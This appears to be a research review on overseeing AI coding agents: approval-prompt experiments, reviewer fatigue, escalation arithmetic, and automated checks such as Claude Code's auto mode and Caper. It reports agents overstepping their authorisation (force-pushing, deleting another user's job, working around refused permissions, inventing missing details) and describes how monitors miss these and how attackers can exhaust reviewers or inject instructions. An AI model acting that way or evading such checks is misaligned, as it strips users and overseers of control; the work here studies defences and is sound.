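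*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists plan review as one of several tools operators can choose from, depending on the length and stakes of a task. Others include letting people edit a proposed action and having the agent flag steps it cannot undo.

### Better information and more friction

Giving reviewers independent evidence has the best experimental support. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 unpaid volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, using one of four versions of an approval prompt. People approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests with a conventional prompt that briefly described the action, 43.3% when the prompt added the action's exact details, and 32.5% when it also added the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps. They approved 24.2% with the last version, which contained the same facts as the log but joined them into a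 single statement, such as that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. A trusted recorder supplied the facts, so reviewers didn't have to rely on the agent's own account.

Most of the improvement came from the extra information. Arranging it well may have helped further, but the plausible range for that effect includes zero. Reviewers caught more with the fullest prompt, but their median decision took 33 seconds, compared with 16 for the conventional one, so 50 prompts would take about 28 minutes instead of 14. The false-alarm rate also rose from 8% to 14%. Such a prompt is practical for a few consequential actions, but probably not for every command.

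Better presentation doesn't always make people more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues redesigned their agent's display to show the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With the new display, 12 participants found errors faster, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right.

Designers can also slow reviewers down on purpose. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having reviewers write down their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation, or asking them, when the stakes are high, what assumption their approval depends on. They don't test these ideas on people who supervise agents, and they acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think harder. Li and colleagues conclude from their attack scenarios that a warning should interrupt the user's work and be easy to verify. Warnings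 without those qualities can backfire. Many participants took them as a sign of openness and trusted the agent more.

### Rotation, practice and experience

Mitchell and colleagues also propose rotating reviewers between tasks and planting known errors to find out who has stopped paying attention. They report no trial of either proposal with people supervising agents. If the decline in Anthropic's experiment was entirely due to fatigue, replacing reviewers before they tire would keep the catch rate near 17% instead of letting it fall to 5%. Reviewers would still miss about five out of six dangerous commands.

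Planted errors look more promising if reviewers are told their results. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks before they started the next three, and the share of hidden defects participants fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain part of the rise, because the study had no comparison group without feedback.

General awareness of the risks seems to do little. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of how software practitioners handle permissions, one participant said that reading "horror stories" about agents had made them more cautious. But in the developer survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after the researchers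 adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about incidents evidently doesn't prevent carelessness, though it probably doesn't cause it. In the study by Li and colleagues, more than 90% of participants who perceived risks said the exercise had made them more careful, but they may not review actions more closely in practice.

Developers in the survey who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving actions, but those who inspected diffs (line-by-line comparisons of the code before and after a change) less often approved four types of action without careful checking, including destructive commands and access to passwords. They may just be more careful people, but a diff also gives a reviewer something concrete to check. When Wu and colleagues asked developers where they wanted an agent to stop and check in, 65% chose changes to critical, live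 or security-sensitive code, and 57% chose ambiguous instructions.

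## Which decisions should reach a person?

Escalation means passing a decision, such as whether to change live code, from an agent or an automated check to a person. It is worth doing when the harm it prevents outweighs the time it takes and the good work it blocks. This comparison can be written as a short formula.

### When a review pays for itself

Suppose an agent is about to take an action that has a probability p of being harmful, and the harm would cost L. Without a review, the expected loss is p·L. A reviewer with catch rate r reduces that loss by p·r·L. But the review takes time worth c, and the reviewer also stops a share f of harmless actions (the false-alarm rate), which loses work worth V each time. The action is harmless with probability 1 − p, so a review pays if

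p·r·L > c + (1 − p)·f·V

If a harmful action costs $10,000, a review costs $1, and the reviewer never stops good work (f = 0), review is worth its cost when p is greater than c/(r·L). For a reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous actions, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, r·L is $1,360, so review is worth its cost if more than about 1 action in 1,360 is harmful. For a reviewer who catches 90%, the threshold falls to 1 in 9,000.

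Even a poor reviewer can therefore be worth a dollar when the stakes are high. But the rule only compares a review with no review, and a review that meets it can still leave most of the risk. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, each action carries an expected loss of $10. The poor reviewer removes $1.36 of that loss and the good one removes $9, so switching to the good reviewer removes another $7.64, far more than the poor reviewer did.

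False alarms raise the rate of harmful actions at which review breaks even. If the reviewer stops 5% of harmless actions and each stop wastes $20 of work, false alarms add about $1 to the cost of each review. The break-even rate is then about 1 in 680 for the poor reviewer and 1 in 4,500 for the good one.

The same arithmetic can show whether a better approval prompt is worth its extra time. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the fullest prompt raised the catch rate from 45% to about 76%, but it raised false alarms from 8% to 14% and took 17 seconds longer. If reviewers cost $100 an hour and the stakes are as above, the fullest prompt costs about $1.67 more per request and is worth using if more than about 1 request in 1,800 is harmful.

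The formula holds only if refusing an action prevents the harm. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several permission requests, but the agent continued with another approach, and the interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the boundary. If a fifth of refused actions happen anyway by another route, the effective catch rate is a fifth lower than the measured one.

Estimating p is also hard. A user's past approvals are a poor guide because, as the same study points out, they may only reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. Reviewers also may not agree on which actions are too risky to allow. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had an AI model label 125 actions by coding agents while playing three kinds of reviewer. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of them safe and the "cautious" one only 45. Overall agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1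 is perfect. The reviewers were simulated and the set was deliberately full of borderline cases, but human reviewers plausibly differ in the same way. Applying the rule doesn't require an exact probability, only knowing which side of the break-even point an action falls on, and for many actions that is obvious.

### Reversible actions

If someone can undo a harmful action, L shrinks to the cost of noticing and repairing the damage. Suppose an agent damages a file under version control and restoring it takes $10 of someone's time. A $1 review by the good reviewer is then worth its cost only if more than 1 in 9 actions is harmful. For the poor reviewer, about 3 in 4 actions would have to be harmful.

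This holds only if somebody notices the error in time. Suppose 1% of these errors go unnoticed until nobody can repair them, and each of those costs the full $10,000. The average loss is then about $110, of which $100 comes from the unnoticed errors, and the good reviewer is worth consulting when more than about 1 action in 100 is harmful. Backups and alerts that expose damage early can therefore partly replace a reviewer. In the branch example, a server that kept deleted branches for a month would make the mistake cheap to fix for every future agent, without anyone reading another command.

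Existing designs roughly follow this logic. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an "approval gate" that sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Fixed rules block the most dangerous actions and allow the least dangerous, and a person decides on the rest. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) would leave low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy. A person would review any action that is irreversible, high-impact or new, that affects the outside world, or that the system has low confidence in.

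A filter based on reversibility alone could remove most approval prompts, since only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's API sample appeared irreversible. Anthropic later used a ten-point severity scale to grade Claude Code sessions. Overwriting a scratch file in the local workspace scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Designers should define reversibility broadly enough to account for leaks. Copying a file to a public website destroys no data, and the copy can be deleted, but the disclosure can't be undone once someone has read it.

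### Learning to defer

So far r has been the same for every action, but a reviewer may be excellent on some questions and no better than the agent on others. Machine-learning researchers worked on this problem well before AI agents, starting with systems that made single predictions. In work that goes back to 1970, a model receives a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and a fixed penalty c for declining to answer, so it should answer only if its confidence is at least 1 − c. Because c is fixed, this rule treats every refusal as equally good, regardless of who takes over.

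*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) builds on a 2018 framework that replaced a fixed penalty for deferring with the performance of an actual expert. It pairs a classifier with a "rejector" that decides whether the classifier or the expert should answer. If all mistakes are equally bad, the best policy is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. So a classifier that is 60% confident should still answer if the expert gets such cases right only 55% of the time, and one that is 90% confident should defer to an expert who gets them right 97% of the time.

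Mozannar and Sontag show that it can be better to train a classifier together with the rule for deferring to an expert than to train the classifier first and then compare it with an estimate of the expert's accuracy. In their example, the cases fall into two groups, and the classifier is too simple to fit both. The expert is always right on the larger group. A classifier trained alone does badly on each group, but one trained together with the rule can be fitted to the smaller group, because the expert will handle the larger one. For agents, this suggests that developers should train and test automated reviewers on the decisions those reviewers will actually make, rather than on all decisions equally.

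### Intervention value

An agent's decisions form a sequence, so the choice to involve a person should depend on how the rest of the job would go with and without help. Intervention value is how much better the expected outcome is if someone steps in than if the agent continues. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares two states in which an agent has the same 82% risk of failure. In one, a more capable helper could still rescue the task. In the other, the agent has already made success impossible, so the helper's time would be wasted and the best choice is to quit. A system that uses only the risk score must treat both states the same way.

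Better calibration doesn't solve this. Suppose a monitor gives three states scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and their true failure rates are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Recalibration corrects the scores but keeps their order, so any threshold on the old scores has an equivalent on the new ones that sends the same states to the helper. Two states that had the same score before recalibration also have the same score afterwards. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, a standard recalibration cut the calibration error of a confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006 but didn't change the quality of the resulting decisions.

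Calibration is still useful for applying the cost-benefit rule. The rule might set the threshold for escalation at a risk of 1 in 1,360, which nobody can apply to a score that doesn't match real frequencies. Zhang and colleagues' result covers thresholds that designers choose freely by testing them, not rules that multiply probabilities by costs.

To measure what risk scores miss, the researchers used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. They could replay the same moment several times and have the agent continue, hand over to an expert, or quit. They then trained monitors on the results and measured regret, the average shortfall from the best available choice. A monitor trained to predict failure had a regret of 0.513. A monitor trained on how well things went after a handover had a regret of 0.094, with the same inputs, type of model and method of setting thresholds. Among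 states with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, the best choice was to hand over in 46% of cases and to quit in 48%, and the two kinds of state were mixed together along the risk scale.

They also ran a live test on 300 new tasks. A controller triggered by predicted failure handed over 48% of episodes and succeeded in 37%. Another, trained on the outcomes of interventions, handed over 35% and succeeded in 45%. Handing over every episode led to success 40% of the time.

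The tests did not use human helpers. The helper was an idealised expert in the replayed tests and GPT-5.4, a stronger model than the agents it helped, in the live test. The live comparison also changed more than the training target, and the researchers can't say how much of the gain came from better handovers and how much from better decisions about when to quit. Under the researchers' scoring, where a success earns 1 and a failure loses 1, the better controller scored only 0.03 higher than giving up immediately on every task. The advantage was also much smaller on two sets of reasoning problems, and on one of them it could have been due to chance.

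*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) shows that intervening can make an agent fail more often, even when the monitor that triggers the intervention is good at spotting failing runs. Given one failing run and one successful run, the monitor ranked the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. When it raised an alarm, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to the agent's instructions. On one set of questions, this cut one agent's success rate from 64% to about 38% but barely changed another's.

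They explain this with a formula much like the cost-benefit rule. Let p be the share of tasks the agent would fail without intervention, r the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and d the share of would-be successes that it turns into failures. Intervention helps only if p·r is greater than (1 − p)·d, so p must exceed d/(r + d). In a pilot with 50 household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so intervention would help only an agent that failed more than 82% of the time. This agent failed 89% of the time, and intervention raised its success rate on the full set of 202 tasks by 2.8 percentage points. A company could run the same kind of pilot with human reviewers before requiring approval.

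*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) argues that researchers should judge alarms for coding agents by whether the action they trigger fixes the failure. A monitor can look accurate just because it recognises difficult problems, and a second attempt may not help with those. Human workload depends on how well a system's errors can be separated from its successes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same 76% reliability.

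The value of human intervention depends largely on what the person knows that the agent doesn't. The user knows whether they meant the branches on the server, so asking is useful even if the agent is fairly confident. But in the invoice example from the previous section, the user can't tell that the file contains forbidden data. Asking them achieves little, however high the risk, unless the prompt shows where the data came from. The value of intervention is harder to measure in real work than in a simulation, because nobody can rerun a real deletion. But an employer could send a random half of low-stakes requests to reviewers and compare the results with the other half.

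### Why asking more can catch less

According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), the number of outputs that need review, multiplied by the time each one needs, can't exceed the reviewer time available. If agents send someone 500 requests a day and a proper check takes 33 seconds, checking them all takes more than four and a half hours. A person with two hours can check 44% of the requests properly or spend about 14 seconds on each, which is less than people in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues typically spent on the most basic prompt.

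The catch rate r therefore depends on how many requests a reviewer gets. Turan models a reviewer who is fully reliable up to some capacity and then loses two percentage points of reliability with every further request, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25 requests, reliability is 80% after 35 requests and reaches the floor after 65. An automated guard scores the 125 actions for risk and sends those above a threshold to this reviewer. A high threshold lets dangerous actions through unreviewed, and a low one tires the reviewer, so the best threshold is in between.

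| Requests the reviewer can handle before tiring | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan says that the curve comes from a model, not a human trial. The formula makes reviewers tire so fast that escalating everything predictably turns out worse. The closest human evidence comes from Anthropic's testers, whose catch rate also fell. But even early in a session, their catch rate was below the minimum that Turan assumes for an exhausted reviewer, so the percentages in the table are probably too optimistic for people like them.

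Even at the testers' catch rates, asking a person to review more calls can mean that they catch fewer harmful ones. Suppose an agent makes 500 tool calls, 10 of them harmful and spread evenly, and a person reviews them all. About one harmful call falls in the first 50, where the catch rate is 17%, and nine come later, where it is 5%, so the reviewer catches 0.6 of them on average. If a filter instead picks out 50 calls that include 8 of the harmful ones, the reviewer catches about 1.4, more than twice as many with a tenth of the prompts. This assumes that fatigue caused the testers' decline, and most of the harmful calls still get through in both cases.

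Fatigue also raises the cost of each prompt. Suppose Turan's reviewer is just past capacity and still has 20 requests to answer, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10,000 loss, for a total expected loss of $200. One more prompt beforehand lowers the catch rate on all 20 by two percentage points, which adds $4 of expected loss to the $1 that the prompt costs in time. In the cost-benefit rule, c should include this $4, so the break-even point rises as the day's queue grows.

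An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions let the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that escalated 26% kept the reviewer fresh, and the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions.

Data from real code reviews are consistent with a slow decline in attention over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. The approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not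 simply become more lenient overall.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, partly because comments fell most among the reviewers whose approvals rose most. But reviewers would also approve more and comment less if they found fewer problems. The agents received updates during the study, and without a measure of how many defects reviewers missed, the data can't show whether reviewers became less careful or the code improved.

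Some organisations already treat reviewers' attention as limited. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting the maximum load each reviewer can sustain, by risk level and time period, and tracking how long requests wait. When staff are short, OpenTable, a restaurant-booking company, can adjust the thresholds at which its AI customer-service agents escalate cases. That is sensible for routine complaints. For irreversible actions, such as deletions, it would be safer to make the agent wait for a reviewer, because a mistake is just as harmful when staff are short.

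### Which questions to ask first

*When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) works out which parts of a decision to send to a human expert when an AI has already assessed all of them and the expert can answer questions about only some. Under its simplest assumptions, the value of asking about a part is how much the human's judgement varies in ways the AI's assessment doesn't predict, multiplied by how strongly that variation affects the final outcome. The best parts to ask about are therefore not always those where the AI is most often wrong, because a constant bias doesn't matter much. If an AI always rates clarity one point too high, a designer can subtract the point, but if it gives everything nearly the same rating, a person has to assess clarity.

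The rule was tested on up to 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The goal was to predict the average score reviewers gave each paper from ten aspects, such as originality and the strength of the evidence. Combining human judgements on three well-chosen aspects with AI ratings of all ten gave an average error within 0.013 points of that from all ten human judgements. Choosing aspects by importance alone, or by how much the human and the AI disagreed, worked substantially worse.

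This study used an AI model to extract the "human" ratings from existing reviews rather than asking reviewers the selected questions. This probably makes the results look better than they would be in practice, but the principle still applies to approval prompts. For the branch deletion, a person adds little by checking the command's syntax, which the agent almost always gets right. Asking whether the user meant the server is much more useful, because the agent can't predict the answer and the outcome depends on it.

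Several agents may also need the same person at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that each lack a piece of information, such as the longest delivery time a purchasing manager will accept. An agent can search old records for it, ask the manager, or get on with other parts of the job. In the model, an agent with plenty of other work often asks earlier than one with none, because it can keep working while it waits for an answer. An agent with nothing else to do may as well search first. In one illustration, adding one unit of other work raised the probability that the manager had to answer a question from 50% to 75%, and this was the lowest-cost policy. A low number of questions is therefore not a good sign in itself.

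The order in which a person should answer agents' questions depends on the whole queue. In another of their examples, task A is urgent but its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't. If only these two are waiting, answering A first is slightly better. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, B should go first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for the third task. A priority score calculated for each task separately can't give the right order in both situations.

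Wang, Liu and Wang therefore estimate a "price of shared attention" for each pair of tasks, which is the extra cost of having them share one person. Suppose that two tasks can't proceed without the manager, who is available half the time, and that delay costs 4 per period for one and 1 for the other. The task with the lower delay cost should wait. It waits two extra periods on average, at 1 per period, so the price is 2. In 864 simulated cases, a policy based on these prices cost 18% to 31% less on average than three standard rules for when to ask. The model shows how to reduce delay, but it assumes that the person's answers are always correct, however many they give. A manager who tires would need to be asked fewer questions than it recommends.

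### Do agents know when to ask?

An agent that recognizes its own uncertainty can escalate decisions that no fixed rule would catch. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code's clarifying questions are over twice as frequent in the hardest tasks as in the easiest, and in the hardest ones they outnumber interruptions by people. Anthropic found that 35% of Claude's stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request, and 11% to get approval before acting. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

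In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested the timing directly by removing or obscuring three to five essential facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. For example, one task was to count the "quick pit stops" in motor races, with no definition of "quick". The agent could ask a simulated human, which returned the missing fact if the question was specific enough. Most gaps became apparent only after the agent had started work.

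Given all the facts and three attempts, the four models solved 67% to 91% of tasks. When they had to decide what to ask, they solved 5% to 39% of the database tasks and 1% to 9% of the programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 uncovered 61% of the gaps in the database tasks, and GPT-5.3-Codex only 14%. The models also often asked irrelevant questions. On programming tasks, only about a quarter of Claude's questions concerned a real gap. The scoring is harsh because one missed gap is enough to fail a task, but this doesn't affect the low figures for gaps uncovered. Newer models may do better.

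Other tests had similar results. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews studies in which models asked too few questions, especially late in long conversations, and made up missing details for a tool call instead of asking for them. An invented detail is hard for a reviewer to catch because the finished command looks complete.

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) examined whether models weigh the burden of asking a person against the harm of a mistake. If the person always gives the right answer, a model should escalate when its confidence falls below 1 minus the burden of asking divided by the harm of a mistake. If a mistake is four times as bad as asking, that threshold is 75%. The researchers gave eight models decisions such as whether a lender would approve a loan, along with a hint and its stated accuracy. The accuracy level at which a model escalated half the time ranged from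 about 53% to more than 91%, and neither the model's size nor its family predicted it. Models also overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the conditions tested.

Clear instructions helped, at least for models that could reason at length. When GPT-5-mini was told how serious an error would be and had more room to reason, its share of correct decisions about whether to escalate rose from 65% to 87%. Further training brought a small model to almost 100%. Without the stated accuracy, its score fell to about 84%, because it had learned to do the calculation but not to judge its own reliability, and so made up accuracy figures.

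*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) studies a system in which a weaker model can defer to a stronger one, and likewise concludes that self-escalation works only if the model's beliefs about its own success are well calibrated. High stakes require very precise calibration. If a question costs $1 and an error costs $10,000, the agent should act without asking only when it is at least 99.99% sure it is right, so it would have to tell a 1-in-1,000 risk from a 1-in-10,000 risk. None of these studies suggests that models can do so. For irreversible actions, it is therefore safer to base escalation on the type of action and treat the agent's own questions as a supplement.

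The skill seems to be trainable. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a mid-sized model for asking relevant questions and uncovering gaps, and it got better at both asking questions and finishing tasks. Training on one kind of task also helped with the other, which suggests the model had learned something general about recognising missing information.

*Is That Clear?* (2026) found that clarifying questions can make users feel better understood and more willing to accept an answer that still has problems, particularly in the parts the questions were about. A user who has just answered even a good question with "only the local branches" may be less likely to check that the delete command removes only those.

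## What can automated checks take over, and what do they miss?

An automated check can review every action an agent takes, without the fatigue a person might feel after 50 prompts. The best-documented example is Claude Code's auto mode, which caught 89% of the planted commands in the tester experiment, while people caught 13.6%. The first error rates, which Anthropic published along with the design in March 2026, suggest that auto mode is good at recognising dangerous actions but much weaker at determining whether the user agreed to them.

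### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, each tool call goes through up to three filters. First, fixed rules approve actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching for text. The user's own allow-rules also apply here, except for very broad ones, such as permission to run any Python program, which would let the most dangerous commands skip the later filters. Second, edits inside the project folder pass unchecked, since the user can usually undo them. Third, everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer, goes to an AI model that Anthropic calls a classifier.

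The classifier works in two stages. The first answers only yes or no, without reasoning, and is instructed to block when in doubt. Actions it allows run immediately. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same information, reasons step by step, and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the system rarely needs the slower reasoning.

Both stages compare the action with what the user authorised, and treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A user who asks "can we fix this?" hasn't told the agent to change anything. In the branch example, the classifier should therefore block the deletion. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job", and the agent searches a shared computing cluster, picks the job with the most similar name and tries to delete it. The classifier should block this too, since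 the job might belong to someone else.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the results because an attacker's instructions usually arrive in them. A separate filter scans the results for such instructions and warns the agent. The classifier therefore lacks some useful facts, such as whether the agent in the cluster example looked up the job's name or made it up. But it did worse on overeager actions when it could also read the agent's messages and the tool results. A version that saw only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

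When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route without working around the block. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry rather than ending the job. After repeated refusals, the decision goes back to a person, but an agent running in the background may have nobody to ask. In the March design, Claude Code ended the job if nobody was available. According to the current documentation, Anthropic's *Permission modes*, it now refuses the action and lets the agent continue. This keeps long jobs running, but the user may not learn until later that the agent was repeatedly blocked.

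### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' work. It measured misses on 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what an employee authorised, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

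The second stage can overturn a block but can't add one, so it can only reduce false alarms and increase misses. It cuts needless blocks from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless calls, but the system then misses about nine of the 52 overeager actions instead of three or four.

This trade is worthwhile only if harmful actions are rare enough. Suppose again that a harmful action costs $10,000 and a needless block wastes $20 of work. By the reasoning of the previous section, the second stage is worth having if fewer than about 1 in 640 actions is harmful. The case for it is weaker if the agent can recover from a needless block with a $1 retry, because harmful actions must then be rarer than about 1 in 12,800. But the first stage alone would block about 1 in 12 harmless actions, and people might switch it off. OpenAI accepted a similar trade in its automated code reviewer, arguing that users bypass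 slow or noisy defences.

A designer could instead ask the user about the actions that the first stage blocks and the second clears. The user would then get about 810 prompts per 10,000 actions. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, only about one of those prompts would concern a harmful action, and a tired reviewer would probably approve it.

The 17% is a rough figure because it comes from nine misses in 52 cases. The true miss rate for actions like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample is small because it includes only dangerous actions that Claude attempted in real sessions and that an employee refused or a later review flagged. It excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to recognise.

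Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise run the agent without any checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action. The tester experiment suggests that few people keep up such careful review for long.

### Why the classifier misjudges consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the dangerous action but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. In one example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes), and the agent decides to force-push, which overwrites the branch's history on the server. The classifier detects the force-push but treats the request as permission, although the user never mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, it treats one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's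 instructions to fix this, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Auto mode misses much more when requests are vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it soon after its release on 128 requests for work on software infrastructure. Each request made the user's goal clear but left open which systems the agent could touch, how far the effects could spread or how much risk was acceptable. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of those it should have stopped. The paper attributes the difference from Anthropic's 17% to its deliberately ambiguous tasks.

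The classifier never checked 36.8% of the actions because they were edits inside the project folder. On the other 160, it did no better than chance, blocking 29.7% of the actions it should have stopped and 31.9% of those it should have allowed. The earlier study of automated checkers in three coding agents is consistent with this result.

The test also casts doubt on the rule that edits inside the project are safe. Agents often edited a file to the same effect as running a command. Version control can restore the file, but it can't undo the edit's effects on other systems. Under the current rules, edits to certain protected files go to the classifier even when the files are inside the project.

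### Later changes and outside tests

Since March, Anthropic has given the classifier more information. When a command could discard unsaved changes to the code, Claude Code now checks whether any exist and passes the result to the classifier. It also checks whether an upload's destination is public, private or trusted. Some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, are now blocked in auto mode whatever the user says, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

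Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode before and after some of these changes, using some attacks that Anthropic never saw. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. The attacks were artificial and more malicious than Claude's ordinary mistakes, so the 7% doesn't replace the 17% miss rate for overeager actions.

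Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether instructions hidden in outside material could take over an agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off, so the result reflects the models' own resistance more than the check. Automated review made a clearer difference in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where 19% of attempts succeeded with full access and about 6% with review. Anthropic commissioned this comparison, and OpenAI updated its reviewer shortly before the results came out.

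### Checking what a command does

Auto mode's classifier mostly judges the text of a command, so it has much the same problem as a person who has to approve "python3 setup.py" without seeing the file. Programmers often run "make clean" to delete files that a computer can easily regenerate, but in some projects the same command may delete the source code too.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that runs an agent's command before deciding whether to approve it. Caper first saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated environment, which has no network access. It then runs the command there and records what happens, but holds back the output from the agent. It turns this record into a short report of the files the command changed, the connections it tried to make and any passwords or keys it read. A separate AI model reads the report together with the user's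 request and the conversation so far. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. If it refuses, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

To test this, the researchers created 102 tasks in which a user asks the agent to run a tool that does the job but also damages a file the user never mentioned. Each task also has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. A reviewer that blocks the command in both versions is strict but hasn't distinguished the harmful tool from the harmless one.

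| What reviews the agent's commands | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Dangerous tasks completed safely | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.6% | 17.6% | none |
| Auto mode in Claude Code | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| Caper in Claude Code | 6.9% | 40.2% | 2.0% |
| Caper's model, without the report | 17.6% | 44.1% | 61.8% |
| Caper's model, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 60.8% | 61.8% |
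| Caper's model, with observed effects | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

The fall from 62.7% to 6.9% is far too large to be chance, and both runs used the same agent and reviewing model. But neither model was Anthropic's (the agent was GLM-5.3-Flash and the reviewer was OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna), so the 62.7% reflects auto mode's design more than the performance its users get. The researchers also built these tasks around harms that a command's text conceals. The improvement was real but much smaller on a broader set of 682 tasks, where 14.8% ended in harm under auto mode and 10.0% under Caper in the same setting.

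The bottom three rows show what the report contributes. Without it, the model prevented much of the harm, but mainly by blocking commands indiscriminately, including most of the safe twins. Asking the model to predict a command's effects reduced harm further but didn't reduce these false alarms. With the report of what had actually happened, it blocked only one safe twin. The same kind of evidence also helped people who were shown the approval prompts tested by Hossain and colleagues, though people's false alarms increased.

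A reviewing model needs good judgement as well as evidence. With a weaker model, the report cut the share of safe twins blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm did not fall. More context can also make a reviewer's decisions worse. When the stronger model saw only the command and its effects, one dangerous task ended in harm, compared with eight when it also read the whole conversation. Each task ran only once, so luck may explain part of this difference, but it fits Anthropic's finding that a classifier is less accurate when it reads the agent's own words.

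Caper adds little delay. The median decision took 3.2 seconds, about as long as the same model needed without the report, and the sandbox added roughly half a second to each approved command. Its main weakness is that it can restore only what is inside the isolated environment. In the branch example, the deletion happens on the team's server. With the network off, the report would show that the command tried to connect, but not which branches it would delete. Caper also covers only shell commands, and Wu, Chen and colleagues didn't test it against attackers who adapt to it.

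### Limits that need no judgement

A sandbox restricts what an agent's commands can reach, whatever the agent intends, so nobody has to work out what the user meant.

Codex starts from such limits. By default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it has no network access and can write only inside the project folder, where the version history is read-only. It has to ask before going beyond these limits. Requests normally go to the user, but users can choose to send them to a second agent instead, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. That agent may allow low- and medium-risk actions, needs evidence that the user authorised high-risk ones, and refuses critical ones.

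*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three it asked the user, who would otherwise have been asked about all 720.

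The reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions in OpenAI's tests. This isn't comparable with the 83% that Anthropic's auto mode caught in March, because OpenAI's cases were synthetic and Anthropic's were real. The reviewer also approved 99.1% of the requests that OpenAI's users had approved, which suggests few false alarms. But people approve so many requests by reflex that agreeing with them isn't strong evidence of good judgement.

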